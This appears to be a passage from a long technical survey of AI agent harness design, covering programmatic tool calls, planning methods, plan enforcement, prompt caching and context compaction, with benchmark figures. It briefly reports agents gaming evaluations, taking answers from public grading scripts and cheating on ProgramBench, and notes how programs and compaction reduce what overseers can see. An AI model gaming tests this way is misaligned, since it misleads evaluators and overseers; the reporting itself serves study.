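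Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. GPT-5.6-Sol improved from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with code, and GPT-5.6-Terra from 73.5% to 84.1%. The other three models did much worse with code: GPT-4o fell from 81.9% to 55.0%, GPT-4.1 from 81.9% to 62.1%, and GPT-5.4-mini from 79.3% to 55.0%. Because of these three, the average over all 14 models was slightly lower for code (77.0%) than for JSON (78.6%). Without them, code averaged 82.3% and JSON 78.0%.

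The collapse came from a trivial formatting error. The three models separated the lines of their programs with a backslash followed by the letter n, which is how programmers often write a line break inside a piece of text. Python needs real line breaks between lines of code, so any program longer than one line failed with a syntax error. The prompt explicitly told the models not to separate lines this way.

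GPT-5.4-mini had this problem although it came out seven months after GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which didn't. This counts against Patel and colleagues' view that the problem was a gap in the models' abilities that newer generations have closed. The harness also made the failure look worse than it would be in normal use, because it stopped after running one program. In a CodeAct agent, the model would have received the syntax error and could have tried again. A harness might also repair the line breaks, as Ark repairs miscounted lines.

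Patel and colleagues also tested chains of 2 to 20 calls in which each call needs a value from the one before. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 80.8% with JSON and 96.2% with code, and for chains of 12 or more calls they report that code led by 18.8 points. They write that all the Anthropic models and the three GPT-5.6 models did at least as well with code in every such test, but in their own results Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.5% on chains with JSON and 73.1% with code. Overall, code was better on chains for six models, worse for seven and equal for one.

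Code had a clearer advantage when a task needed many independent calls at once. With JSON, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote out every call for tasks needing up to 70, began to omit some at 72, and never produced a complete set at 100. With code, it managed all 100, because a loop takes no more code for 100 items than for ten. GPT-5.6-Sol also managed 100 calls with JSON, so the limit doesn't apply to every model.

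All these results have a serious limitation, which Patel and colleagues acknowledge. The functions only returned their own inputs. In one task, the model had to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. Its program called the circumference function, then calculated the circumference itself and passed that number to the next function. This works for geometry, but if the first function looked up a customer's account number, the model couldn't supply the result. So the chain test mostly measures whether a model can write out a series of calls in advance, rather than how it uses their results.

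*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, September 2026) compared separate tool calls, programmatic calls, a plain shell and two mixed versions, using tools that did real work. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 tasks in a simulated software company and 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law.

In the software company, Opus 4.8 scored 44.9% with separate calls, 52.9% with programmatic calls and 69.4% with the shell. GPT-5.5 scored about the same with separate calls (45.3%) and programmatic calls (45.1%), but reached 67.1% with the shell. On the professional tasks, both models scored slightly lower with programmatic calls than with separate ones, and about 5 to 7 points higher with the shell. Programmatic calls used 15% to 57% fewer tokens than separate calls.

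These results suggest that putting the same tools inside a program saves tokens but doesn't reliably make an agent more successful. The shell's lead is harder to interpret because the shell also let the agent do things for which the researchers had written no tool. The gain may come from this wider range of actions as much as from the use of code. During development, agents with a shell also cheated by taking answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts and by reading files about simulated coworkers instead of contacting them. The researchers blocked both methods before the final runs.

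Programs also failed more often than separate calls. In the software company, 65.2% of programmatic calls reported success, compared with 93.3% of separate calls. Mak and colleagues suggest that coordinating several tools and handling their errors is harder inside one program. That is probably part of the reason, but shell commands also combined several operations, and 92.1% of them succeeded.

### One action, many effects

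With separate tool calls, the model chooses every next step. When the model writes a program that calls the tools, the program makes some of these choices between model calls. In an example from Anthropic, the program checks servers in three regions and stops at the first healthy one, so the number of checks depends on the servers' responses.

The delay before the model sees results matters more when the tools change something. A program might search a mailbox for old newsletters and delete every match. If the search term is too broad, the program may delete 4,000 messages instead of 12 before the model receives any result. With separate calls, the first surprising result would enter the conversation before the next deletion. A user who approves the program also approves all its deletions, without knowing how many there will be.

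How much an observer can see depends on where the tools run. In Anthropic's system, the developer's software receives each call from a program as a separate request, so it can record or refuse any one of them, such as a deletion. Cloudflare's harness also handles every call. But a harness with a shell tool may record only the command and its output. In Mak and colleagues' software company, a typical shell call contained four commands but counted as one tool call. So the medians of 12.8 calls per task with the shell and 14.0 with separate calls don't mean that the agents did similar amounts of work. Exact repeats made up 16.2% of separate calls but only 0.3% of shell calls, perhaps because the repetition happened inside the commands.

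Generated code also lets a person or other software read the whole program before any of it runs and, in some systems, prove that it follows certain rules. Separate tool calls don't allow this, because the model hasn't written the later calls when the first ones run. But reading the program doesn't show everything it will do. Its branches depend on data it hasn't fetched yet, and its imports depend on the files it finds, which may include a module planted by an attacker.

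## Who decides the next step

Code generated by the model determines some of an agent's steps between model calls. Other designs fix the steps even earlier, in a plan the model writes before any tool runs or in a graph a developer defines before any user makes a request.

| Design | When it chooses the next call | What the choice can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step (the basic planner) | After each result | The request and every result so far |
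| Whole plan first | Before the first call | The request |
| Developer's graph | Before the request arrives | The request and results, but only at branches the developer foresaw |
| Plan, then replan after a failure | Before the first call and after each failed call | The request and, after a failure, the results so far |

Choosing the steps early saves model calls and lets a person read the plan before any of them run. But steps chosen early can't respond to data the planner hasn't looked at yet. Costa and colleagues give definitions for identifying exactly which tasks this rules out.

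### Data independence

Costa and colleagues define a task as *t* = (*q*, *T*, *D*). Here *q* is the user's request, *T* is the list of tools, and *D* is the set of starting data the task allows for, such as all possible mailboxes. For each *d* in *D*, certain sequences of tool calls, each ending in a final answer, solve the task. Call the set of these sequences *S*(*d*). Queries to the model don't count as part of a sequence. The task is data independent if

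```
⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅     (the intersection over all d in D)
```

A task is data independent if the same calls and the same answer solve it whatever the data contain. Otherwise, it is data dependent.

Realizability concerns whether a particular agent can do the task. Let run(*d*) be the sequence that the planning loop produces with planner *P*, model *M* and starting data *d*. The planner realizes the task under that model if

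```
run(d) ∈ S(d)     for every d in D
```

The agent has to succeed on all the data the task allows for, so one successful run proves little. To study a planner separately from the model, Costa and colleagues sometimes ask only whether there is some model with which the agent would succeed. If the agent would fail even with a perfect model, the planner is the obstacle.

Suppose a user wants to send the top three emails in their mailbox to a colleague on Slack. Two calls are enough:

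```
read_emails(number=3)
send_message(to="Bob", message=#read_emails_0)
```

The name #read_emails_0 stands for whatever the first call returned, so the same two calls work for any three emails. If the second call had to contain the text of the emails instead of a name, every mailbox would need a different call, and the task would fail the definition. Whether the task meets the definition also depends on *D*. If *D* includes an empty mailbox, and the right response to it is to send nothing, no single sequence fits every case.

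The earlier request to complete today's tasks in a to-do app, by contrast, is data dependent. One user's list includes booking a table for Friday, and another's includes paying the electricity bill. The agent can start by reading the list in both cases, but after that it needs different tools, so no single sequence of tool calls completes both lists.

### Passing results by name

Costa and colleagues describe a variable-passing planner that gives the model names like #read_emails_0 in place of results. In the same style as the basic planner, it looks like this:

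```
1   def variable_planner(state, message):
2       history, memory = state
3       if message is Tool(result):
4           name = new_name()
5           memory[name] = result
6           message = Tool(name)
7       history = history + [message]
8       state = (history, memory)
9       if message is User or Tool:
10          return state, Query(history, all_tools)
11      if message is ToolCall(tool, inputs):
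12          return state, MakeCall(tool, fill_in(inputs, memory))
13      if message is Assistant(answer):
14          return state, Finish(answer)
```

When a result arrives, the planner stores it in its memory under a new name (lines 3 to 5) and puts only the name into the conversation (lines 6 and 7). The model can use the name as an input to a later call. Just before that call runs, the planner replaces the name with the stored contents (line 12).

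This planner can solve only data-independent tasks, assuming again that the model always gives the same reply to the same input. Consider two runs with the same request but different mailboxes. The first query contains the request and the tool descriptions, so it is the same in both runs, and the model makes the same call. The tool returns different emails, but the planner replaces both results with #read_emails_0, so the second query and every later one are also the same. The planner therefore produces one sequence of calls for all mailboxes. If that sequence solves the task for each of them, it belongs to every *S*(*d*), so the task is data-independent by definition.

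A model that samples its replies may choose different calls in different runs, but it can't match its choice to data it hasn't received. If the harness shows the model whether a call failed, for example through an error message, it reveals something about the data that the model can use to choose the next call.

To handle the to-do list, the planner needs a way to read what is in a variable. It can use an "inspect" tool to put the contents into the conversation, or it can send them to a second model that has no tools and ask a question about them. Suppose the task is to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them contains a meeting request. The second model answers yes or no, and the main model inspects that answer. If it is yes, the second model extracts the date and the participants, and the main model passes them to the calendar tool by variable name. The main model has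 then received only one bit of information about the emails. Costa and colleagues want to limit what it sees in this way for security reasons, and a fuller version of their planner uses labels to decide which results to hide.

How often this matters depends on the type of task. Costa and colleagues sorted the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark set in simulated apps, and found that 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks were data dependent, compared with about 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks. Many of the other tasks still needed a second model to summarize or extract text.

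Without those extra tools, the variable-passing planner using GPT-4o completed 38% to 57% of tasks, depending on the app, whereas the basic planner completed 70% to 99%. Even the lower figures are too high. Costa and colleagues classified all the travel tasks as ones the planner couldn't do, yet it completed 43% of them. They attribute this to lucky guesses, gaps in the scoring and tasks where doing nothing counted as success. A guess can succeed because the benchmark tests each task on only one set of data, whereas realizability requires success on every possible set.

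### Planning everything first

An agent that writes its whole plan before acting has the same limitation. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, express the two approaches in symbols. For a request *q*, with actions *a* and results *o*, the model π chooses

```
step by step:      a_t ~ π(q, a_1, o_1, ..., a_(t-1), o_(t-1))
whole plan first:  (a_1, ..., a_T) ~ π(q)
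```

A plan drawn from π(*q*) can't depend on the data. It can refer to future results only through placeholders, as the variable-passing planner does, unless it contains branches, which make it a program. Early systems of this kind include ReWOO (2023) and LLMCompiler (2024). *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) summarizes ReWOO as separating reasoning from observations and LLMCompiler as scheduling calls in parallel.

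Otani and colleagues at Megagon Labs ran the closest controlled test of the two approaches. They gave four models the same tools and worked examples and varied one instruction in the prompt, which told the model to write either the whole plan at once or one action at a time. If a tool call in a plan failed or returned nothing valid, the model wrote a new plan for the remaining steps. The test used about 3,000 questions that required looking up facts in databases or Wikipedia, and each model attempted every question three times with each method.

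The two methods were about equally accurate, scoring within four percentage points of each other in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. Step-by-step agents used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens because every model call repeated the tool descriptions and the history.

Two of the three large differences favoured planning ahead. Gemini-3-Flash scored 84.5% on one question set with whole plans and 69.1% step by step, and on another it scored 74.9% and 57.7%. When it worked step by step, it often repeated exactly the same call after a failure, on 29% and 36% of the questions in those two sets, compared with 2% or less when it planned ahead. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to write a complete route to the answer makes a model rethink its approach. The third large difference favoured working step by step. Qwen3 scored 61.5% that way on the Wikipedia questions and 51.7%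 with whole plans.

The questions suited planning ahead, though. One example asks whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The agent looks up Google and Instagram, follows the link from Instagram to its owner, and compares the two companies' employee counts. The same calls work whoever owns Instagram, so the task is data independent. Otani and colleagues didn't test exploratory tasks, where they think working step by step may still be better.

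Replanning after a failure wouldn't help much with the to-do list either. Reading the list succeeds, so nothing triggers a new plan, and the agent continues with the calls it guessed beforehand. To handle such a task, a plan-first agent has to replan after surprising results as well as failures, or leave some steps open. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a mixture in which the plan sets only the larger goals and a separate step-by-step loop works towards each.

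Replanning too often can also hurt an agent's performance. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, had Llama-3.3-70B write a plan before every action, at fixed intervals or never, in a graph-searching task and a simple Minecraft-like game. In both, the model did best when it replanned at an intermediate interval. They suggest that an agent wastes moves going back and forth when it keeps changing its plan.

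### The case for graphs

In a dependency graph, each node is a step, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second needs the first's result. A scheduler starts each step once all the steps it depends on have finished. The fixed email pipeline described earlier is a graph with all its nodes in a row. Some toolkits, such as LangGraph, also let the model's output determine which of several arrows to follow.

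*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, April 2026) argues in detail for replacing the usual loop with a graph. In Wei's design, a planner (which may be a model) writes a graph for each task, software checks it, and nothing can change it while it runs. Wei argues that this has three advantages over a loop.

Wei describes a bug fix that takes a loop 11 turns but a graph only 6 rounds, because the graph runs independent searches and file reads in parallel. The example is an illustration, not a measurement, and it assumes that the loop makes one call per turn. Models can also request several calls in one reply, which would save some of those turns. But Wei points out that a scheduler always runs independent steps together, whereas a model may not request them together. The example also runs two rival patches at once, although Wei says elsewhere that the design excludes competing branches.

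Wei also wants to limit recovery from failures. The harness must first retry a failed step, then try changing the step's settings, and only then request a new plan. Each step *v* has a time limit τ(*v*) and a maximum number of retries *b*(*v*), so, apart from time spent waiting for people, one version of the plan can't run for longer than

```
Σ τ(v) · (b(v) + 1)     (the sum over all steps v)
```

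Ten steps with one-minute limits and two retries each would take at most 30 minutes. This guarantees a maximum time, but the steps could still produce wrong results, and the number of new plans needs its own limit. A graph without such limits is no safer than a loop. In an informal survey of 70 open-source projects, Wei noticed unbounded failure loops in three of the four graph-based systems.

The remaining advantage is that every new plan gets a version number, so an investigator can tell which plan was in force when something went wrong. In a loop, by contrast, the model may depart from its original plan with no explicit record of the change.

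An agent running in a loop can adapt immediately to what it finds, which is the usual argument for loops. Wei's design deliberately gives up much of this ability. It is meant for engineering tasks whose dependencies the planner can state in advance, and it allows a new plan only after lesser repairs have failed. If an agent opens a file and discovers that the bug is somewhere else, no step has failed, so execution continues as planned. Wei also acknowledges that the scheduler can't detect unnecessary dependencies, which would slow the run.

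Wei calls the work a position paper and presents a design for future experiments but reports none. So only argument supports the claims that graphs make agents faster in practice and easier to control and debug.

### Enforcing a plan

There is better evidence on the related question of whether it helps to enforce a plan in code instead of just putting it in the prompt. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain loop, the same loop with a plan added as text, and four types of harness that impose a structure. A "fixed" harness follows the original plan, and a "revised" one updates the plan after each step. In a "hierarchical" harness, an orchestrator divides the task into subgoals and hands them to workers. A "search" harness carries out several candidate plans and has a judge pick the best result.

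The table gives success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the three models, on household tasks (ALFWorld), software problems (SWE-bench) and two sets of web tasks.

| Tasks | Plain loop | Plan as text | Fixed | Revised | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
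| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% | 58.0% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 5.7% |

Across three models and four sets of tasks, adding a plan as text made little difference, raising the success rate in six cases and lowering it in six. The best enforced structure usually did much better, but no single structure was always best, and on Mind2Web no method beat the plain loop for this model. Revising the plan after each step beat a fixed plan in seven of the 12 cases, which is too narrow a margin to settle whether planning ahead or adapting works better.

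Search has an unfair advantage because it gets several attempts, so Oota and colleagues also gave the plain loop three attempts and the same judge. Search still led by 12 to 38 points on ALFWorld and 15 to 23 points on WebArena, so extra attempts don't explain all of its lead. These results make Wei's general idea more plausible, but the experiments didn't test the speed of parallel work, the recovery rules or the plan versions.

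Oota and colleagues had models choose the structure for each task, and found no reliable evidence that these choices were better than the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks.

Training can change how useful a plan is, so comparisons of planning methods partly reflect what the model was trained to do. *HiPER* (2026) reports that, before reinforcement learning, telling a small model to plan and then execute reduced its success rate on ALFWorld from 8.3% to 2.9%. After reinforcement learning with one standard method, the planning version beat the step-by-step version by 13.1 points.

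### What a written plan predicts

In an ordinary loop, a plan is just more text in the conversation. The basic planner never compares tool calls with the plan. The model may follow the plan, skip parts of it or write a new one halfway through.

Oota and colleagues measured how often agents with a plan in the prompt carried out all its steps in order, allowing for extra actions in between. The agents did so in 12% to 45% of runs on ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, depending on the model, and in 42% to 68% on WebArena. They followed long plans least often. On ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but almost none with eight or more. These figures are rough because it is often unclear whether an action counts as carrying out a step. The automatic checker used to judge this agreed only modestly with two human annotators, who agreed with each other about as little.

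Programming agents also depart from their plans. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analyzed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a programming agent whose standard plan is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and test the patch. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the problem was easy. When the researchers told Devstral-small to patch first and reproduce the bug afterwards, it often did them in the usual order anyway. Even without a plan, agents followed parts of the standard one, presumably because they had learned it in training. So an agent whose actions match its plan may not be following the plan.

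The plan's text still affects how often the agent succeeds. Removing the standard plan lowered the success rate of all four models that Liu and colleagues tested, and repeating the plan every five steps raised the rate. A plan with an important phase missing tended to be worse than no plan.

Li and colleagues found an even stronger effect on an agent's next action. They wrote pairs of plans that differed only in which of two pieces of information to look up first, and tested them on 160 customer-service and office tasks. Switching the order changed the probability that the agent looked up a given item first by 60 to 99 percentage points. In the retail tasks, for example, GPT-5.6-Luna looked up item A first in 91% of runs if the plan put A first, and in 0.3% if it put B first. Without a plan, it looked up A first in 85% of runs. Someone who compared only the runs without a plan and those with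 the A-first plan would see a difference of six points and might wrongly conclude that the model was ignoring the plan.

These findings are compatible because Li and colleagues measured one early choice, while Oota and colleagues required every step of the plan to happen in order. A written plan can be good evidence of what an agent will do next but poor evidence of what it will do ten calls later, after it has received ten results that weren't available when the plan was written.

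A sensible plan also doesn't mean that the agent will succeed. Oota and colleagues had a model rate plans for ALFWorld, and the ratings barely correlated with success (at most 0.18). DeepSeek's plans for the ordinary loop received some of the highest ratings but led to its lowest success rate of any planning method. In Li and colleagues' full-length runs, the effect of supplying a plan ranged from a 19-point drop in success rate to an 8-point gain, with no clear effect on the retail and airline tasks.

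When a harness shows the user a plan and asks for approval, the user is approving only some text in the model's next prompt, unless the harness also refuses calls that depart from the plan. Refusing such calls makes the plan a much better guide to what will run, but the agent must then ask for approval again whenever it finds something unexpected.

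## What the model is shown at each step

A plan, user instruction or tool result in the conversation can affect the next action only if the model receives it. The basic planner therefore sends the whole conversation with every model call. This gets expensive, and in a long run the conversation eventually becomes too long for the context window.

### The cost of sending everything again

Suppose an agent's opening prompt is 5,000 tokens long, each iteration adds 1,000 tokens, and the agent makes 50 model calls. The first input has 5,000 tokens, the second 6,000 and the last 54,000. With an opening prompt of *p* tokens, *a* tokens added per iteration and *n* calls, the inputs total

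```
n·p + a·n(n − 1)/2  =  50·5,000 + 1,000·(50·49)/2  =  1,475,000 tokens
```

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. A run of 100 calls would need 5,450,000 input tokens, 3.7 times as many.

Most of this is repetition, because each input begins with the entire previous one. With prompt caching, the company running the model stores the results of processing one input and reuses them when the next input starts the same way. If this works perfectly, the 50 calls process 54,000 new tokens and read the other 1,421,000 from the cache.

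Providers charge between 0.05 and 0.5 times the normal input price for cached tokens, according to *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026). If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the example's inputs cost as much as 196,100 full-price tokens, a saving of 87%.

In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured how much caching saved with a web research agent, using 40 sessions for each model and cache setting. The best setting cut costs by about 80% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 48% for GPT-4o and 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But every prompt began with 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions, and caching only those saved about as much as caching everything. So these figures don't show how much caching saves in runs where the conversation is much longer than the instructions.

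### Why the start has to match exactly

As a model processes a token, it computes numbers that it will use when processing later tokens, and the cache stores these numbers. They depend on all the tokens that came before, so if one token changes, the stored numbers for everything after it are wrong, even where the text is the same. The cache is therefore useful only up to the first difference. Moving the current time from the top of a prompt to the end makes almost all of the cache usable instead of none of it.

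Bolin lists several changes that break the cache in Codex, including changing the available tools, switching to another model (which has its own instructions), and changing the sandbox settings, the approval rules or the current folder. Changing only the order of the tools also breaks the cache, and a bug in Codex once caused this by listing tools from MCP servers in an inconsistent order.

When the sandbox settings change during a run, Codex keeps the original message describing them and adds a new one at the end of the conversation. This preserves the cache, but the conversation then contains two descriptions of the sandbox, and the model has to follow the later one.

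### What long inputs do to accuracy

Caching makes long inputs cheaper but doesn't help the model use them. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on maths, question answering and programming. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the inputs grew, even when the models could find all the relevant information and the inputs were well within the advertised limits. Performance fell by a similar amount when the relevant information came immediately before the question.

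Agents also do worse when they have more data to read. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) has 15 office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and emails, in versions with between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens of data. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96.0% of the tasks with the least data and 14.7% with the most, while GPT-5.2 fell from 72.0% to 21.3%. One agent fetched the first 100 products from a shop that had more than 200, found no match and stopped. Another read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

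These drops overstate the effect of length alone, because more data also means more work and the largest version doesn't fit in Claude Opus 4.5's window of 200,000 tokens. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) kept the tasks the same and padded the input. Grok 4 Fast, which has an advertised window of 2 million tokens, scored zero at 200,000 even on harmless tasks. Refusal rates on harmful tasks also shifted unpredictably with length. All the models in these three experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

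### Ways to shorten a conversation

The simplest method is to drop old tool results. The harness replaces each one with a short placeholder and leaves the call in place, so the model can see that it read a file but not what the file contained.

In compaction, the harness usually has the model summarize its work, then starts a new conversation from the summary. Harnesses typically do this when the conversation fills 90% to 95% of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Some harnesses also keep the original request and the last few iterations word for word.

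An agent can also keep notes in files and read them when needed. *ACM* (2026) combines this with compaction. The agent decides when to compact, and the harness saves the removed messages where the agent can look them up later.

The main agent can hand part of the task to a sub-agent with its own conversation. The sub-agent might make 40 searches, but only its answer enters the main conversation.

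At first, Bolin explains, Codex compacted a conversation only when the user typed a command. The model then wrote a summary in ordinary language, which Codex used as the new input. Codex now compacts automatically once the conversation passes a set length, using a special OpenAI service. The service returns a shorter list of items, including an encrypted one that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". Only OpenAI can decrypt this item, so users can't check that it includes an important instruction, as they could with the old summary.

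### Comparing the methods

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods in one harness, with four models and four window sizes. The table shows the success rate and average cost per task for the largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, on 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified.

| Method | 32,000-token window | 128,000-token window |
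|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4%, $0.26 | 59.8%, $2.08 |
| Drop old tool results | 51.4%, $2.57 | 65.2%, $2.47 |
| Drop them, but let the model recall them | 53.6%, $2.70 | 67.4%, $2.64 |
| Summarize | 58.4%, $1.25 | 65.8%, $2.54 |
| Drop with recall, then summarize if still too long | 55.6%, $1.45 | 65.8%, $2.33 |

With a small context window, any method of managing the context is far better than none, mainly because a run without one fails when the conversation overflows. On average across the four models, the advantage shrank from 35.7 percentage points at 32,000 tokens to 2.7 at 128,000, while the share of unmanaged runs that overflowed fell from 78.7% to 8.7%. The choice of method mattered much less than having one. Models rarely recalled a dropped result, and in 36 of the 64 settings with a recall tool, they never used it.

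*The Complexity Trap* (2025) also found little difference in success between using summaries and dropping old tool results. Both methods more than halved the cost of a programming agent. But such savings depend heavily on the price of cached tokens, and Fan and colleagues list only one input price for each model.

Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues randomly deleted old reasoning, tool results or both from the conversations of two programming agents in 9,400 runs on 100 software problems. When they left the two latest iterations intact, the number of problems solved did not drop significantly in 37 of 42 comparisons. Deletion lowered the estimated cost in 26 of the 42 comparisons when all input tokens had the same price, but in none of them when cached tokens were priced at a tenth of the normal rate.

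The earlier example shows why. When the agent makes its 41st call, the input has 45,000 tokens, and 44,000 of them are in the cache. If the harness first deletes the oldest tool result, which is 800 tokens long, only the 5,200 tokens before it still match the cache, and the model has to process the other 39,000 without the cache. The input then costs as much as 39,520 full-price tokens instead of 5,400. Each later call saves the equivalent of only 80 full-price tokens, so the deletion takes more than 400 further calls to pay for itself.

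One large cut to the context is much more efficient than many small ones. Suppose that after 50 calls the harness replaces everything since the opening prompt with a 2,000-token summary. If output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, as Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues assume, the savings cover the cost of the summary in about four calls. *CTXAgent* (2026) lets the model decide when to compact, and its instructions accordingly advise doing so after a substantial piece of work rather than after every step.

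This calculation assumes that the agent doesn't have to repeat work. In the experiment, agents reread deleted results 1.5 to 5 times as often as results that were still in the conversation. If the harness deleted tool results before the model had received them, agents often failed completely. When the harness deleted every result this way, one agent solved none of the 100 problems. The other solved 14, perhaps because the model remembered the published fixes.

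For office tasks with 128,000 tokens of data, Zeng and colleagues report these success rates:

| Method | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 21.3% | 38.7% |
| Drop old tool results | 12.0% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Summarize | 13.3% | 24.0% | 36.0% |
| Notes in files | 8.0% | 30.7% | 44.0% |
| Programmatic tool calling | 24.0% | 30.7% | 49.3% |

Each figure comes from 75 runs, so a difference of 2.7 points amounts to only two tasks. The gains from programmatic tool calling are larger, probably because programs keep most of the data out of the conversation.

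In the same study, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.0% of the tasks in the basic harness but only 26.7% in Anthropic's harness, which offers sub-agents. In some runs the model started many sub-agents without giving them the tools they needed, then had to do the work itself. The two harnesses also differ in other ways, so these results don't show that sub-agents are a bad idea in general.

Discarding all previous tool calls can help search agents. *LoHoSearch* (2026) tested a harness that does this, restarts from the original question and checks the final answer. The harness raised the score by 14 points on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, but by less than 7 on a harder set of questions.

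Newer models also seem to cope well with compaction. Salle and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on three benchmarks with tasks that take hours. The models scored about the same whether the harness compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Compacting early adds summaries and compacting late lengthens inputs, so either both did little harm or their effects cancelled out. On PaperBench, where agents reproduce research papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with early compaction and about 0.60 with later compaction. No other method beat ordinary summaries, but the PaperBench results come from just three papers with two runs each.

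### What summaries leave out

Success rates may not show that an agent has lost instructions. In ProgramBench, one of Salle and colleagues' benchmarks, agents must rebuild a program from scratch. Three rules in the prompt forbid cheating by copying the original, using the internet or wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the harness's instructions explicitly called for constraints that should persist. Each new summary builds on the last, so a missing rule rarely reappears.

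The average number of rules left out per summary varied widely between models, from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Losing the rules doesn't explain why agents began to cheat, because the cheating started before the first compaction.

Salle and colleagues also examined 269 instructions from 44 real programming sessions. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. The researchers suggest that models write summaries to help them continue the task, which they can do without knowing which files are off limits. A prohibition may also exist only in the conversation, whereas a half-finished feature is visible in the code.

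A harness could prevent much of this by copying the user's messages word for word into every new conversation. Fan and colleagues' harness does this for the initial request. A harness would also need to copy any instructions that the user adds during the run.

Training may also improve summaries. *CompactionRL* (2026) and *RECAP* (2026) train models on runs that include compaction. *RECAP* notes that one summary can affect many later actions, so it is hard to work out which summary deserves credit for a success.

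### Whether the model gets its reasoning back

Many models write out their reasoning before each tool call. The harness or the model's provider can include this reasoning in later inputs or remove it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report from May on a family of Chinese models, expresses the choice in symbols. If *H* is the conversation and the model produces reasoning *r* and action *a* before receiving result *o*, the next conversation is

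```
reasoning kept:     H + [r, a] + [o]
reasoning dropped:  H + [a] + [o]
```

If the harness drops the reasoning, the model sees that it ran a test but not which suspicion led it to do so. The report says that keeping the reasoning improved results consistently, but gives no figures. MiniMax (2025) had published some six months earlier:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped |
|---|---|---|
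| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| Tau² (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 |

MiniMax trained the model to work with its earlier reasoning, so removing that reasoning makes the input unlike the training data, though the performance of other models may drop less.

Keeping earlier reasoning seems to help little on programming tasks. MiniMax reports a gain of only 2.2 points, and Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found no significant loss when they deleted all reasoning more than two iterations old. When they also deleted the latest reasoning, the agents solved about as many problems, but one agent's runs became roughly twice as long.

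DeepSeek has changed how long its models keep their reasoning. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) says that an earlier rule for dropping reasoning made the model reason through the whole problem again at every tool call. V3.2 therefore keeps its reasoning until the next user message. But some harnesses send tool results as user messages, so the model still loses its reasoning after every call. DeepSeek-V4 keeps all reasoning in conversations with tools, even across user messages, according to a passage from its technical report that appears in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026).

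Reasoning kept in the conversation may still be removed later. In MiniMax's own web search tests, the harness dropped all the model's replies and tool results whenever the conversation passed 30% of the maximum length.

### The log and the input

A harness may save every message of a run in order. Until the first compaction, this log also shows what the model received at each call. After that, the model's input differs from the log. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* formally describes the model as choosing its action from the current input alone, without needing information about whether the harness added to the conversation, cut it or rewrote it.

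In an example from *AgentSwing* (2026), a search agent had spent 23 iterations mostly on wrong guesses about a rapper's identity, but had just found a promising clue. The harness shortened the conversation in three ways and let the model continue from each version. The model went back to a broad search when everything was discarded, and stuck to one of the wrong guesses when it was given a summary. It followed the new clue and soon found the answer when it was given only the latest messages. The log of the first 23 iterations is the same in all three cases, so a reader can't use it to explain why the model did different things next.

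Suppose a user writes "don't change the payment code" early in a session, and the agent changes it 300 messages later. If a summary left the instruction out, the model chose that action without seeing the instruction. In that case, the fault lies with the harness, or with the model for how it wrote the summary. An auditor who finds the instruction in the full log may wrongly conclude that the model ignored it.

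A summary can also add things that aren't in the log. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts from widely used agents and found that most call for decisions and next steps. After compaction, the agent can't distinguish between a plan that the summarizing model invented and a fact that a tool established. An auditor can, but only by comparing the summary with the original messages.

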